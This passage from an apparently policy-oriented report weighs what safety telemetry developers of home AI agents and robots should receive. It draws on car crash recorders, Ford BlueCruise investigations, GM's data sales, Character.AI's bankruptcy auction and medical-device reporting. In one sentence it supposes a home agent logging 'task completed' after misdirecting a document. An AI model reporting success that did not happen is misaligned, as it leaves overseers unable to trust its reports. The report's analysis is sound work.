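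British Columbia has also sued OpenAI, asserting that one telephone call to the police could have prevented the attack (Owen, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). The province's attorney general said that after the attack, OpenAI refused to give the province the shooter's chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

Tumbler Ridge supports monitoring in one respect, because the software noticed the account and people reviewed it. But the case also puts pressure on developers to report more households. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would now refer the same account to police, and that it had made its criteria more flexible because a person planning violence may not mention a target, a method or a time. Looser criteria will probably flag more dangerous people, but also more novelists, frightened parents and angry teenagers. Because false alarms outnumber real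 ones when harm is rare, police would visit the homes of some innocent families.

A home agent would make such decisions harder. A robot with cameras might record a gun on a kitchen table, a bag of pills or a bruise on a child's arm, and its developer would have to decide what each meant. CIPPIC, a technology law clinic at the University of Ottawa, argues that Canada's parliament has set no clear framework for what AI companies must do when they detect potentially dangerous behaviour. Without one, developers will write their own rules. A company that receives only fault codes from a robot's hands has far fewer of these decisions to make.

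### When the company is sold

1X's privacy policy lets the company pass personal information to a buyer. Many companies have a similar clause, and few customers have reason to think about it until the company is in trouble.

Character.AI, a service on which people talk to AI characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its platform up for auction. The first known bidder, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, had existed for one day when Character.AI chose its offer to open the bidding. *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that the company tried to keep the backer's identity secret, but a judge made it name Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday* (Hong, 2026) reports that the opening bid was $10 million and placed no privacy limits on the buyer.

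Forty-two attorneys general objected to a plan to auction Character.AI users' private chats. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), the sale would include the chat histories of more than 21 million US accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. Some users had discussed self-harm or eating disorders with characters that posed as therapists. Under the proposed terms, the buyer would not have had to follow Character.AI's privacy policy or honour requests to delete data, and could have resold the data. In that policy, the company had told users that it did not sell personal information for money.

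The records for sale also included risk scores that Character.AI had given to users it flagged. A developer of home agents might keep similar scores, perhaps marking a household where someone often asks about medication doses. The developer would have created the scores to protect people, but a buyer could see them as signs that someone in the household is ill or in difficulty.

The objections seem to have had some effect. The company announced on December 2 that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of over $32 million (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*, 2026). The company said it was not selling to a data buyer, that users' information would move with the platform so they could keep their accounts and chats, and that no accounts or data of users under 18 would transfer. The court is due to consider the sale on December 7 and 8.

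Excluding minors' accounts is an improvement, but it would do little for children in a home with an agent, because the account would normally belong to a parent. A buyer could receive years of a child's questions, bedtimes and homework as part of the parent's data, unless the developer had kept the child's records separate or never collected them.

### Living with a record

Even if nobody misuses the data, people may behave differently because they know it exists. In *Long-term Effects of Ubiquitous Surveillance in the Home*, Oulasvirta and colleagues (2012) installed cameras with microphones in ten volunteer households in Finland and logged the use of computers, phones and televisions. Over six months, participants reported annoyance and anxiety, and they hid some things from the system, for example by changing what they did in front of the cameras. Many also got used to the surveillance,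 including some who still disliked it.

The households had volunteered, so the experiment probably left out those who would have minded most. But its surveillance was far heavier than most telemetry, so it can't show how people would react to a robot that reported only its faults. Still, it suggests that a lack of complaints after six months is poor evidence that a household is comfortable, because people may have stopped having certain conversations in the kitchen.

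### Don't households accept this already?

Millions of families have bought smart speakers and indoor cameras, but these sales are limited evidence that households would accept telemetry from an agent. In *Alexa, Are You Listening?*, Lau, Zimmerman and Schaub (2018) studied 17 people who used smart speakers and 17 who did not. The users expressed few concerns about privacy, which suggests that telemetry might not bother them. But their explanations often rested on an incomplete understanding of the risks, and some were resigned to losing privacy rather than content with it. Several of the non-users had avoided speakers because they did not trust the companies. Sales figures leave out non-users, as well as everyone who lives with a speaker that someone else bought.

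Helen Nissenbaum, a philosopher of technology, offers a more basic reply in *Privacy in Context* (2010). She argues that people do not give up their privacy by sharing information, because privacy depends on whether the information moves in a way that fits the setting it came from. She describes a flow of information by its subject, sender, recipient, type, and the condition on which it moves. A patient who tells a doctor about heavy drinking expects the doctor to tell a specialist. If the doctor tells the patient's employer, the same information reaches a different recipient under a different condition, and the doctor has wronged the patient.

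On this account, parents who put a camera over a crib have accepted that they will receive video from the nursery, but not that a contractor who labels furniture will too. Judging safety telemetry means comparing it with flows of information that people already expect at home. A repairer who comes to fix the dishwasher sees the kitchen, finds the fault and leaves. An error code from a robot's hand is similar, especially if the developer uses it only to find faults. A complete log of the evening's chores is more like a housekeeper's nightly report to her agency on what the family did. Most families would dismiss a housekeeper who made such reports, even if the agency wanted them to train better housekeepers.

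Nissenbaum argues that a new flow of information can be legitimate, even if it breaks with custom, when it serves the purposes of a setting better than the old rules did. Doctors report measles to health authorities without asking each patient's permission, since this protects other people and the authorities need only a few facts. A developer could make the same argument for collecting telemetry from a robot that might leave the gas on in thousands of kitchens. Its case is weaker because it also wants to improve its product and train its next model, and because it sells to the people whose data it collects, which a health authority doesn't usually do.

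Survey evidence suggests that the public also cares about the conditions under which data is shared. *Discovering Smart Home Internet of Things Privacy Norms Using Contextual Integrity* (Apthorpe et al., 2018) surveyed 1,731 American adults on the acceptability of 3,840 combinations of device, information, recipient and condition. People were more accepting when the owner had consented, and they disliked data being used for advertising or stored indefinitely. However, respondents were judging imaginary cases, and a developer cannot infer from an owner's consent what the nanny would accept.

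The developer also has less control over the condition than over any other part of the flow. It can keep a promise to use a recording only for safety for years, but then a judge can order it to preserve the recording, or a bankruptcy court can approve a sale. Safety telemetry therefore suits the home best when the data would be harmless even if the developer could not keep its promise. A grip error would interest a litigant or a new owner about as little as it interests an engineer, but a video of the kitchen could interest them much more.

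## What do crash recorders in cars show?

Nearly every new car in the US has an event data recorder, which saves a few seconds of technical data around a crash and otherwise keeps nothing. The recorder is usually part of the module that controls the airbags, and its data stays in the car until somebody downloads it. Many newer cars also send data wirelessly to their makers during ordinary trips. US regulators have dealt with both systems for years, and public investigations have shown in detail where each one failed. Cars are therefore good evidence about how much data a developer needs to receive from a product in use.

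### How the recorder works

*Event Data Recorders* (2024), a rule from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes this form of event-triggered recording. The recorder continually overwrites a block of temporary memory, just large enough for one record, until a jolt exceeds a set threshold or an airbag fires. It then copies readings from before and during the crash into permanent memory. A crash may cut off the car's battery, so a capacitor supplies enough power to finish the copying.

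Crash recorders keep a narrow record, which must include the car's speed, the throttle or accelerator position, and whether the brake was on. Some also record steering, engine speed and whether the anti-lock brakes engaged. NHTSA does not require them to store anything that identifies a person. Carmakers must ensure that a tool for downloading the data is on sale, so investigators can usually read a recorder without the maker's help.

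Even this small record can settle a dispute over whether the driver or the car caused a crash. In 2010, NHTSA began collecting data from recorders in Toyotas while investigating claims that the cars had accelerated on their own. A driver who pressed the wrong pedal may sincerely remember braking, but the recorder shows whether the brake was on. According to NHTSA, the resulting study helped determine the root cause of each crash. A family and a robot's developer could have a similar dispute over whether the robot or a person knocked over a lamp.

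Deciding how many seconds to keep is harder. NHTSA proposed eight in 2004 but settled on five in 2006, at two readings a second, because it worried that a longer record might overload the processor and lose data. Researchers at Virginia Tech later found that five seconds was often too short. Recorders missed the start of the driver's steering in 80% of rear-end crashes, 64% of intersection crashes and 88% of crashes in which a car left the road. Using recordings of everyday driving, the researchers estimated that 20 seconds would cover what drivers did before the crash in 90% of cases. Intersection crashes need the longest recordings, since a driver may roll through a stop sign long before the impact.

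The 2024 rule therefore requires 20 seconds of data at ten readings a second, which raises the number of readings per measurement from about 10 to about 200. At 75 miles an hour, a car travels 55 feet between readings under the old standard and 11 feet under the new one. NHTSA estimated the cost at $0.87 to $2.20 per vehicle.

Carmakers were supposed to comply with the new standard by September 2027, but several petitioned for more time. NHTSA's *Event Data Recorders* (2026), published in May, extends the deadline. A quarter of each large maker's recorder-equipped cars must meet the standard from September 2028, half from September 2029, three-quarters from September 2030 and all of them from September 2031. Parts suppliers had argued that longer recordings might need bigger capacitors, new circuit boards and new crash tests. Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, replied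 that the change required little more than software and a small amount of memory.

Some new cars will therefore still use the five-second limit 25 years after it was chosen. A developer could lengthen a robot's buffer with a software update if the robot has spare memory, but an industry-wide standard may take much longer to change. This is a reason to choose a generous buffer length at the start, particularly since the device overwrites almost everything it holds.

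The standard also applies only to cars that have a recorder. In 2012, NHTSA proposed making recorders compulsory, but it dropped the proposal in 2019 because almost every maker already installed them. It estimated that 99.5% of light vehicles from the 2021 model year had one. But because recorders remained voluntary, the industry had leverage when NHTSA asked for better recordings. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a trade group whose members make most cars sold in the US, warned that some makers might disable their recorders if they could not redesign them by 2027. NHTSA cited that risk when it granted the delay, because disabled recorders would give researchers no data.

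### Who owns the recording

Under the Driver Privacy Act of 2015, the data in a recorder is the property of the car's owner, or of the lessee if the car is leased. Other people may retrieve it only under certain exceptions. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Driver Privacy Act of 2015* (2015), a report on the bill, lists five:

- a court or an administrative authority authorises it;
- the owner or lessee consents, or agrees to a subscription that describes how others will retrieve and use the data;
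- NHTSA needs it for an investigation or inspection, and personal information stays confidential;
- emergency medical services need it;
- researchers use it to study traffic safety, without personal information or the vehicle's identification number.

The law has no exception specifically for the car's manufacturer, so the manufacturer normally needs the owner's consent. If a similar law covered home robots, the record of a fall would belong to the household, and the developer would have to ask for it. The household could also use the record as evidence against the developer if the robot had injured somebody.

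But the Act's protections have gaps. A buyer who signs up for a connected service may consent to retrieval without thinking much about it. The court exception leaves owners exposed to the kind of order that made OpenAI preserve deleted chats, though a recorder holds far less data. The Act also covers only data from the recorder. The committee expected recorders to be separate from the equipment that operates self-driving cars, and a carmaker can learn a great deal about a driver from other systems.

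Physical security is another weakness. A working group at the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers told NHTSA that unauthorised people could use a car's diagnostic port to take or delete the recording. It proposed an electronic lock that would open only for the owner and those with a legal exception. NHTSA declined to add this to the 2026 rule because it was outside the scope of what the agency had proposed. The problem would be worse in a home, where a repairer, relative or ex-partner might be alone with the robot for hours.

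### Reports that depend on what the maker knows

A recorder is useful once somebody knows about a crash, but it doesn't alert anyone. Since 2021, NHTSA's Standing General Order has therefore required certain companies to report crashes involving driving automation. The order covers partial automation (Level 2), which steers and controls speed while the driver watches the road, and automated driving systems, which do all of the driving in at least some conditions.

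NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out the current reporting rules. A company must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if it happened on a publicly accessible road, the system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it, and the result was serious. A result is serious if someone died or went to hospital, an airbag inflated, or a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user was hit. For automated driving systems, companies must also report crashes after which a vehicle needed towing and many that only damaged property.

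The company must report a serious crash within five days of receiving notice of it. NHTSA defines notice broadly, as information from any source and in any form, including news stories, customers' complaints and lawsuits. The company must report even if it has not verified the facts. But it has no duty to look for crashes, so it does not have to report one it has not heard about.

NHTSA's web page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a maker with advanced telemetry may report more crashes than one without it because it learns of more of them. Most cars with Level 2 systems belong to private owners, and the maker may never learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. Suppose two makers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One receives a signal whenever an airbag inflates and reports 95, while the other relies on complaints and reports 20. Comparing the totals would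 make the first maker's cars seem almost five times as dangerous.

Real totals differ by much more than that. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, reviewed the Level 2 reports from July 2021 to December 2025 in *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026). Tesla had submitted 2,439 of them, about 85%, while nine other carmakers had each submitted fewer than ten. Tesla listed telematics, the car industry's word for telemetry, as the source of 83% of its reports. For all the other companies combined, the figures imply a share of roughly a quarter.

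Telemetry probably doesn't explain the whole gap. Tesla's drivers may use the system more, or its cars may crash more often per mile with the system on. The public can't tell from these reports because companies do not have to state how many miles their cars drive with the system on. Some commenters asked NHTSA to collect mileage, but it declined in May 2026, saying it uses the reports as an early warning of defects rather than to rank companies. It can still request mileage when it investigates. A public list of accidents involving home robots would have the same problem unless it also showed how many robots were in use and how each developer learned of its accidents.

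### Two fatal crashes that Ford missed

The NTSB's figures come from its investigation of two crashes involving BlueCruise, Ford's Level 2 system, which lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on certain highways. On the night of February 24, 2024, a Ford Mustang Mach-E using BlueCruise in San Antonio hit a Honda that had stopped in the middle lane, killing the Honda's driver. The Ford was travelling at about 75 miles an hour, and neither its driver nor the car braked. Eight days later, another Mach-E using BlueCruise hit two stationary cars in Philadelphia, killing the drivers of both. It was travelling at 72 miles an hour where the speed limit was 45.

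Ford learned of the San Antonio crash about two weeks later, when its staff saw the driver's post on an internet forum for Mach-E owners. It reported the crash to NHTSA the next day. It learned of the Philadelphia crash after about a month, when NTSB investigators contacted it. In both cases Ford met its duty to report, which began only when it learned of the crash.

Ford had plenty of data, since both cars carried several systems that recorded or transmitted information. But these systems did little to help Ford notice the San Antonio crash.

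| System in the San Antonio car | Where the data went | What it captured |
|---|---|---|
| Event data recorder | Stayed in the car | The last five seconds, including speed and the absence of braking |
| Driver-monitoring module | Stayed in the car | Where the driver looked in the last five seconds, and one photograph of him |
| BlueCruise module | Stayed in the car | Nothing about the crash |
| First telematics program | Ford | About ten minutes of the trip, ending five and a half minutes before the crash |
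| Second telematics program | Ford | Alerts about the driver's attention, with the last reading six seconds before the crash |

The first telematics program recorded data every second on approved highways, including the car's location, its speed and the width of its lane. The second recorded when the car warned the driver to look at the road, which it did 29 and 8 seconds before the impact. Neither program transmitted whether an airbag had inflated. Ford had designed both programs to evaluate how BlueCruise worked, so it could collect data on a driver's movements and lapses of attention without learning that he had been in a fatal crash.

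Ford's emergency-call feature uses the driver's phone to call 911 after a crash, but it is off by default. The San Antonio car made no call. The Philadelphia car did, but the crash data that reached Ford did not show whether BlueCruise was on. One of Ford's systems could signal a crash and others could show that BlueCruise was active, but none reported both.

Ford required drivers to agree to share the data before they first used BlueCruise, though owners could later opt out and keep the feature. Someone who agreed because they thought the data would make driving safer might have assumed the company would at least notice a fatal crash. A household that lets a robot's developer receive video could make the same mistake.

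### What the recordings missed

The recorders inside the cars also had problems. The San Antonio car's BlueCruise module should have saved images of the road and shown whether the car had detected the Honda, but it failed to do so. Ford suggested that the module might have lost power, but the car's hazard lights were still flashing when the police arrived, and the NTSB never found the reason. In Philadelphia the module worked but kept only the last two seconds before the impact, which was too short to establish how a car ahead had moved before it swerved around the stopped vehicles.

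The recorder in one of the stationary cars, a Toyota Prius, did not record the crash. It could detect an impact from behind, but only with the ignition on, and the driver had probably switched the car off. A robot that falls down the stairs while charging or in standby could likewise leave no record if its designers had assumed that accidents happen only during chores.

Police in San Antonio could read the ordinary event data recorder themselves, but investigators needed Ford to retrieve and decrypt the BlueCruise data, and Ford needed a special tool from a supplier. The NTSB concluded that without that help, neither its staff nor the police could have established whether BlueCruise was on. If only the developer can read a robot's records, it has a great deal of control over what outsiders learn about an accident.

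The driver-monitoring module in San Antonio is especially relevant to AI agents because it recorded both the driver's behavior and the system's assessment of it. In the last five seconds, he looked mostly at the central screen, where he was following directions to a charging station, and only glanced at the road. The system still classified him as attentive, with medium to high confidence. Ford had designed it so that even a short look at the road restarted the timer for the next distraction alert.

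A Ford spokesperson said that investigators had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise", according to a CNN story carried by KVIA. This is compatible with the NTSB's criticism, since the monitoring system could misjudge the driver without breaking. If Ford had received only error codes and the system's own assessment of the driver, it would have seen no sign of the mistake, which was revealed by the record of his gaze. A home agent might similarly log "task completed" after sending a document to the wrong person, and a developer that received only this status would count the session as a success.

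### Should makers have a duty to look?

The NTSB can recommend changes but can't order them. In letters of April 14, 2026, the NTSB (2026) asked NHTSA to require new Level 2 cars to notify their makers of any crash the makers must report. It also asked for recorders to log when partial automation is on, what alerts it gives and which faults occur. It had been making similar requests about recording since 2017. According to the NTSB's crash report, the European Union already requires recorders in new passenger cars to capture the state of their accident-avoidance systems, while NHTSA dropped a plan to consider such a rule in 2025.

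In comments on the Standing General Order, Consumer Reports (2026), a US nonprofit that tests products, proposed going further. Any maker with the technical ability to receive data from its cars or monitor their performance would have a duty to identify and report incidents. Consumer Reports pointed to Ford, which was already using telematics to develop BlueCruise. Under this proposal, a company that used its connection to the car for product development could not claim that it didn't know about crashes.

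The Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents carmakers, took the opposite position in comments filed the same day. It asked NHTSA to end Level 2 reporting, arguing that the driver remains responsible for the car and that the agency has other sources of information about defects. It also objected that the definition of notice was already too broad, because companies must check every crash they hear about, including many that turn out to be irrelevant. The group expects this work to grow as Level 2 systems spread. Its members and other makers sent NHTSA an average of about 18,000 claims and notices a year between 2018 and 2022 under an older reporting scheme.

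Ford's experience partly supports this complaint. Only about 8% to 14% of the incidents that first came to its attention were potentially reportable, but staff had to review the rest too. Much of that work is needed because Ford has to work out from claims and phone calls whether BlueCruise was on. A short automatic message stating that an airbag had inflated and BlueCruise was active would spare staff some of this work and would also reveal crashes that nobody reported.

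In May 2026, NHTSA kept both Level 2 reporting and its definition of notice. It said the Level 2 reports had informed many investigations. It asked the White House budget office to approve the order's reporting requirements for another three years, and it plans to make the order a permanent regulation, so the dispute is likely to return.

For home agents, the NTSB's proposal is a better model than the one from Consumer Reports. A duty to look wherever it can might require a company that runs an agent on its own servers to search every family's conversations. It could also encourage developers to build products that they can't monitor. The NTSB instead lists a few serious events and asks for a signal when one occurs. A robot's developer could learn that the machine had fallen on someone without receiving data from the rest of the evening.

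### How General Motors used its data

Ford collected driving data but failed to use it to find crashes. General Motors used such data commercially in a way that many of its customers had not expected. The FTC alleged that GM used a misleading sign-up process for its OnStar connected service and Smart Driver feature, then collected precise locations and driving behaviour from millions of vehicles and sold the data without drivers' consent. The buyers included consumer reporting agencies, which compile files on people for businesses such as insurers. Braking hard to avoid a child could therefore have added to a record that an insurer might use to price the driver's policy.

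MLex's *US FTC finalizes order settling claims that GM, OnStar sold geolocation data* (2026) reported that GM settled and the FTC finalised its order in January 2026. The order bars GM from giving location or driving data to consumer reporting agencies for five years. For 20 years, GM must get clear consent before collecting, using or sharing such data, with some exceptions, and must let customers request a copy or deletion of their data. It must also delete data it collected without that consent and ask the companies that received the data to do the same.

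Insurance and data-industry groups objected that the five-year ban would hurt drivers who wanted discounts for careful driving. The FTC (2026) replied that those drivers could still send data straight to their insurers through a phone app or a device in the car. This keeps a useful service available but requires drivers to choose it separately. A family could similarly choose to send a home robot's data on falls to an older relative's doctor without letting the developer sell it.

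The order also lets drivers opt out of nearly all data collection, with narrow exclusions for safety, software updates and communications that the customer starts. It thus separates safety from commercial use, which 1X's opt-out for NEO does not clearly do. But that separation depends on what counts as safety. Steve Banton, a member of the public, asked the FTC to narrow the safety exemption and require GM to log each use of it. The FTC left the exemption unchanged, citing the importance of safe driving. A log would have been sensible, because without one outsiders cannot easily tell whether GM has begun to count product research as safety.

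A crash recorder can capture the same hard-braking data that GM sold, but it keeps the data only if a crash follows, and that data belongs to the car's owner.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Crash recorders work because a crash is a physical event that a sensor can detect. Engineers can disagree about the threshold, but a car that loses 34 miles an hour in a fifth of a second, as the Ford did in San Antonio, has plainly hit something. Sensors can similarly detect a robot falling or its arm hitting a person. Many errors by software agents produce no such physical signal. An agent performs the same steps whether it forwards a medical letter to the right relative or the wrong one, so its developer would need a different kind of trigger.

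The relevant history may also be much longer for an agent than for a car. Twenty seconds of data is usually enough to show what a driver did before a crash, but an agent might order food containing nuts because it misunderstood a remark about a child's allergy three weeks earlier and stored the mistake in its memory. A short buffer would preserve the order but not the conversation that explains it. A buffer long enough to hold both would also record weeks of the household's daily life.

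Even a short buffer can expose private information, because an agent can open a tax return, a therapist's bill and a daughter's messages in twenty seconds. Robot developers can reduce this problem by saving joint positions and grip forces instead of video, but this is harder for developers of software agents, which work mostly with text.

Ordinary crash recorders do not show whether a person or a machine was in control, which matters for robots that people sometimes operate remotely. If NEO drops a pan, its owner will want to know whether the AI or a 1X employee was moving its hands. The engineers who proposed the lock for crash recorders also have a standard for logging whether a human or a machine was driving. NHTSA treats such logging as separate from event data recorders and has not adopted the standard. A robot's log would need only the time and a label for AI or human control, and it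 would reveal almost nothing about the household.

Ownership is also less straightforward in a home. Under the Driver Privacy Act, the recording belongs to the car's owner, who may not be the driver. The Ford in Philadelphia was registered to someone with the driver's surname. A household robot's legal owner might control recordings of a spouse, a lodger and a nanny, any of whom could have good reason to keep those recordings from the owner.

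The most difficult difference between cars and home agents is that cars crash in public. NHTSA's order covers only publicly accessible roads, where a fault in one person's car can kill a stranger, so the public has a strong claim to know about it. Most accidents with a home agent will affect the people who chose to use it or who live with them. The public's claim is therefore weaker, though it is stronger when the same fault could be present in thousands of homes.

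Crashes on public roads also have witnesses. Police arrived within minutes of both BlueCruise crashes, and Ford learned of the one in Philadelphia because federal investigators were already asking questions. If an AI agent pays the wrong plumber, however, the only trace may be a line on a bank statement, and the family may assume that one of them made the mistake.

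## What does the monitoring of medical devices show?

Medical devices, unlike cars, often fail without anyone noticing. A wire in a patient's chest can crack, and nobody may know until the implant gives a needless shock. The maker may hear about this from a hospital or the patient, and US law requires makers to report serious cases to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices. Many heart implants also send data from the patient's home to the maker's server. Both the reports and the implant data have been in use since at least the mid-2000s, and in one well-documented case they led to very different findings about the same fault.

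### Who has to report

The reporting rule is Part 803 of Title 21 of the federal regulations. The FDA's *Mandatory Reporting Requirements* sets out who must tell whom:

| Who reports | Deaths | Serious injuries | Malfunctions likely to cause either if they recur | Usual deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturer | To the FDA | To the FDA | To the FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Importer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer | 30 calendar days |
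| Hospital, nursing home or similar facility | To the FDA and the manufacturer | To the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | No duty | 10 working days |

A manufacturer must report within five working days if it has to act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to the public, or if the FDA has asked for faster reports. MedTech Dive notes that reporting is voluntary for clinicians and patients, so people don't have to report a device that fails at home.

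As with carmakers, the duty covers only events the company has heard about, but the rule makes it hard for a company to avoid learning of them. The eCFR's *If I am a manufacturer, what reporting requirements apply to me?*, the government's online text of the rule, counts information "from any source". Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *21 CFR Part 803* (2024), a manufacturer generally becomes aware of an event when any of its employees does. Manufacturers must also keep a file of complaints, including spoken ones, and evaluate whether they have to report each one. If a similar rule covered home robots, the developer's 30 days to report would have started when a mother told a support agent that the robot had crushed her son's finger.

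### How much the reports miss

Problems with medical devices can go unreported by hospitals, so the manufacturer never learns of them. *Early Warning of Problems Is Hampered by Severe Underreporting* (1986), by the GAO, the US Congress's audit agency, surveyed a national sample of hospitals about ten kinds of device and found that 99% of the problems had never reached the FDA. Hospitals reported roughly half of the problems to nobody outside the hospital. Even when a device had injured a patient, they told an outside organisation less than half the time.

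The survey covered 1984, just before manufacturers had to report. GAO expected the new duty to help only slightly, because manufacturers can't pass on what hospitals don't tell them. Congress extended the duty to hospitals in 1990, but compliance remained poor. In 2016 the FDA inspected 17 hospitals after scandals over two surgical instruments, one of which could spread hidden cancer. Jeffrey Shuren, who ran the agency's device division, wrote that hospitals should have reported many of the events its inspectors found, but didn't (Insurance Journal's *FDA Cites Hospitals for Under-Reporting of Injuries from Medical Devices*, 2016).

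The FDA had more success when it worked closely with a smaller group, its MedSun network of more than 350 hospitals, clinics and nursing homes. According to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Medical Device Reporting* (1997), hospitals in the network each send about 7.5 reports a year, compared with 0.045 per hospital before. Hospitals that join are probably more conscientious than average, but that is unlikely to explain a more than 160-fold difference. The FDA has often first learned of a problem from MedSun's reports.

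The reports that do arrive go into a public database called MAUDE, and more than 95% of them come from manufacturers, according to RAPS, an organisation for regulatory professionals. BMJ Group's *Late adverse event reporting may prevent early detection of patient safety concerns* describes a study of 4.4 million manufacturer reports from September 2019 to December 2022. Manufacturers filed 71% of them within the 30-day deadline. About 600,000 were late, two-thirds of those by more than five months, and another 685,000 had missing or invalid dates. The late reports included 1,004 deaths.

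Three manufacturers and 13 devices accounted for more than half of the late reports, so the delays may reflect the practices of a few companies more than those of the industry. But lateness was more common for the riskiest class of device (22.4%) than for the safest (6.9%). The researchers couldn't tell why manufacturers were late or whether anyone was harmed as a result.

Manufacturers also misclassify some deaths. *Reporting of Death* (2021) used software to search MAUDE for phrases such as "patient expired", with people checking a sample of the results, and estimated that 17% of deaths were in categories like "injury" or "malfunction". The FDA routinely reviews every report marked as a death but not every report of other kinds, so a misclassified death may not get reviewed. A developer that sorted an agent's incidents automatically could overlook serious ones in the same way.

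MAUDE also lacks the data needed to calculate a rate of harm, as do the reports on driving automation. *Adverse Event Landscape of Pulsed Field Ablation Catheters* points out that the database doesn't record how many procedures doctors perform with each device.

### Six million reports out of public view

For two decades, MAUDE was also incomplete because the FDA, starting in 1997, let some manufacturers send quarterly summaries of well-known problems instead of reporting each one. In *Statement on agency's efforts to increase transparency in medical device reporting*, Shuren said the agency had granted 108 such exemptions, which left its staff more time to look for new dangers.

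The FDA received these summaries, but patients and most doctors couldn't see them. *FDA Releases Vast Trove of Hidden Medical Device Injury and Malfunction Reports*, by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ), reported that breast implant makers had used the programme to report more than 350,000 apparent injuries. Madris Tomes, a former FDA data analyst, found cases in which implants had ruptured or moved inside patients' bodies. The FDA ended the programme in 2019, after investigations by ICIJ and KFF Health News (*Hidden Harm*), and released more than six million reports.

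A narrower programme survives. It lets manufacturers summarise certain malfunctions, but not deaths or serious injuries, and the summaries are public. That division seems sensible for home agents too, since minor faults, such as a robot dropping a sock, don't need individual reports. But if a developer and a regulator agree privately on which injuries are routine, buyers can't find out how common those injuries are.

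### From the implant to the clinic

A pacemaker keeps the heart beating steadily with small electrical pulses, while an implanted defibrillator can also give a strong shock to stop a dangerous rhythm. Both record the heart's rhythm and the condition of their own battery and wires. In a typical system, a bedside transmitter or phone app collects this data by radio and forwards it to the manufacturer's server. The server compares the readings with set limits and puts the results on a website for the patient's clinic. If a reading crosses a limit, the clinic also gets an email or text message, and a nurse or doctor decides whether to call the patient.

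*Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* (Calvanese, D'Amore et al., 2026) describes how clinics sort these alerts. A red alert, for a low battery or a possibly broken wire, needs a rapid response, while a yellow one can wait. A clinic can also switch off alerts that add no new information, such as those for an irregular heart rhythm that a patient always has. This reduces false alarms but requires somebody who knows the patient.

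The data can be very personal. Some implants track breathing, physical activity and heart rate at night. Boston Scientific's HeartLogic combines such measurements into a single score and alerts the clinic when it reaches 16. It detects about 70% of episodes of worsening heart failure, often weeks ahead. An implant can measure how well someone slept, which reveals more than the bedtime an agent's developer could infer from when the agent falls idle.

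### Two trials with different results

Researchers have tested whether this monitoring helps patients, but hardly anyone has tested whether monitoring consumer products helps their users. The most favourable result comes from IN-TIME, a trial of 664 people with heart failure at 36 centres (Geller, Lewalter and colleagues, 2019, *Implant-based multi-parameter telemonitoring of patients with heart failure and a defibrillator*). All the patients had implants that could transmit data daily. The researchers randomly chose half of them for monitoring and hid the other half's data from everyone until the trial ended. After a year, 3.4% of the monitored patients had died, compared with 8.7% of the others.

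A central unit in Leipzig checked the data and told the patients' own doctors about anything unusual. It passed on 1,225 observations, but 819 of these were only that an implant had sent no data for more than three days. Doctors followed up many of these gaps, but only four led to an extra appointment, compared with 95 of the other 406 observations. Much of the monitoring work therefore went into finding out why the data had stopped.

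The REM-HF trial was larger and found no benefit. Morgan, Kitt and colleagues (2017), in *Remote management of heart failure using implantable electronic devices*, followed 1,650 patients at nine English hospitals for a median of 2.8 years. The monitored group sent data once a week. Trained staff reviewed 79,325 downloads and acted on 3,534 occasions, most often by phoning the patient. There was no meaningful difference in how many patients died or had an unplanned hospital stay for heart or circulatory problems: 42.4% of the monitored group and 40.8% of the rest.

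Several differences between the trials could explain this. IN-TIME's data arrived automatically every day, whereas REM-HF's patients had to send theirs. REM-HF's staff also looked for trends instead of responding to alerts. IN-TIME's patients, especially those without monitoring, died at a higher rate than patients in comparable trials, so there were more deaths to prevent. The result is still somewhat puzzling because monitoring did not significantly reduce hospital stays for heart failure. The researchers also didn't systematically record changes in treatment, so they couldn't show how monitoring had saved lives. Biotronik, which made the implants, paid for the trial.

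Analyses that pool more trials find a modest and uncertain benefit from monitoring. *Remote Monitoring of Heart Failure in Patients with Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillators* combined eight trials in 2021 and found no significant effect on deaths. *Enhancing Heart Failure Management* found in 2025 that the odds of death were 17% lower with monitoring, but it also included systems that don't use implants.

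Calvanese and colleagues argue that the benefit of monitoring depends more on a prompt response than on the technology. In one trial with no overall benefit, patients whose clinics contacted them appropriately after an alert did better than those under usual care. Clinics may have found it easier to reach patients who were healthier to begin with, so this comparison is weaker than a randomised one. But the result fits what happened at Ford and OpenAI, which had data that nobody acted on in time.

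### How monitoring exposed a faulty wire

The case for using telemetry to find product faults is stronger. A defibrillator connects to the heart through a thin insulated wire called a lead. Medtronic's Sprint Fidelis lead tended to fracture, and a fracture can produce electrical noise that the defibrillator detects as a dangerous rhythm. It then shocks a heart that is beating normally, sometimes dozens of times. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of these leads by October 2007, when Medtronic stopped distributing them. Medtronic's *Urgent Medical Device Information* (2007) identified fractures as a possible or likely contributing factor in five deaths.

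Medtronic had three ways to estimate how often the lead failed. Using the broken leads that doctors sent back, its *Performance Update for Sprint Fidelis Leads* (2007) estimated that 99.2% of leads lasted 30 months. But a doctor can leave a broken lead in the body and add a new one beside it, so many broken leads never came back. Medtronic was also following 654 leads at 17 hospitals. That study didn't depend on returns, but its effective sample was down to 84 patients by around 30 months.

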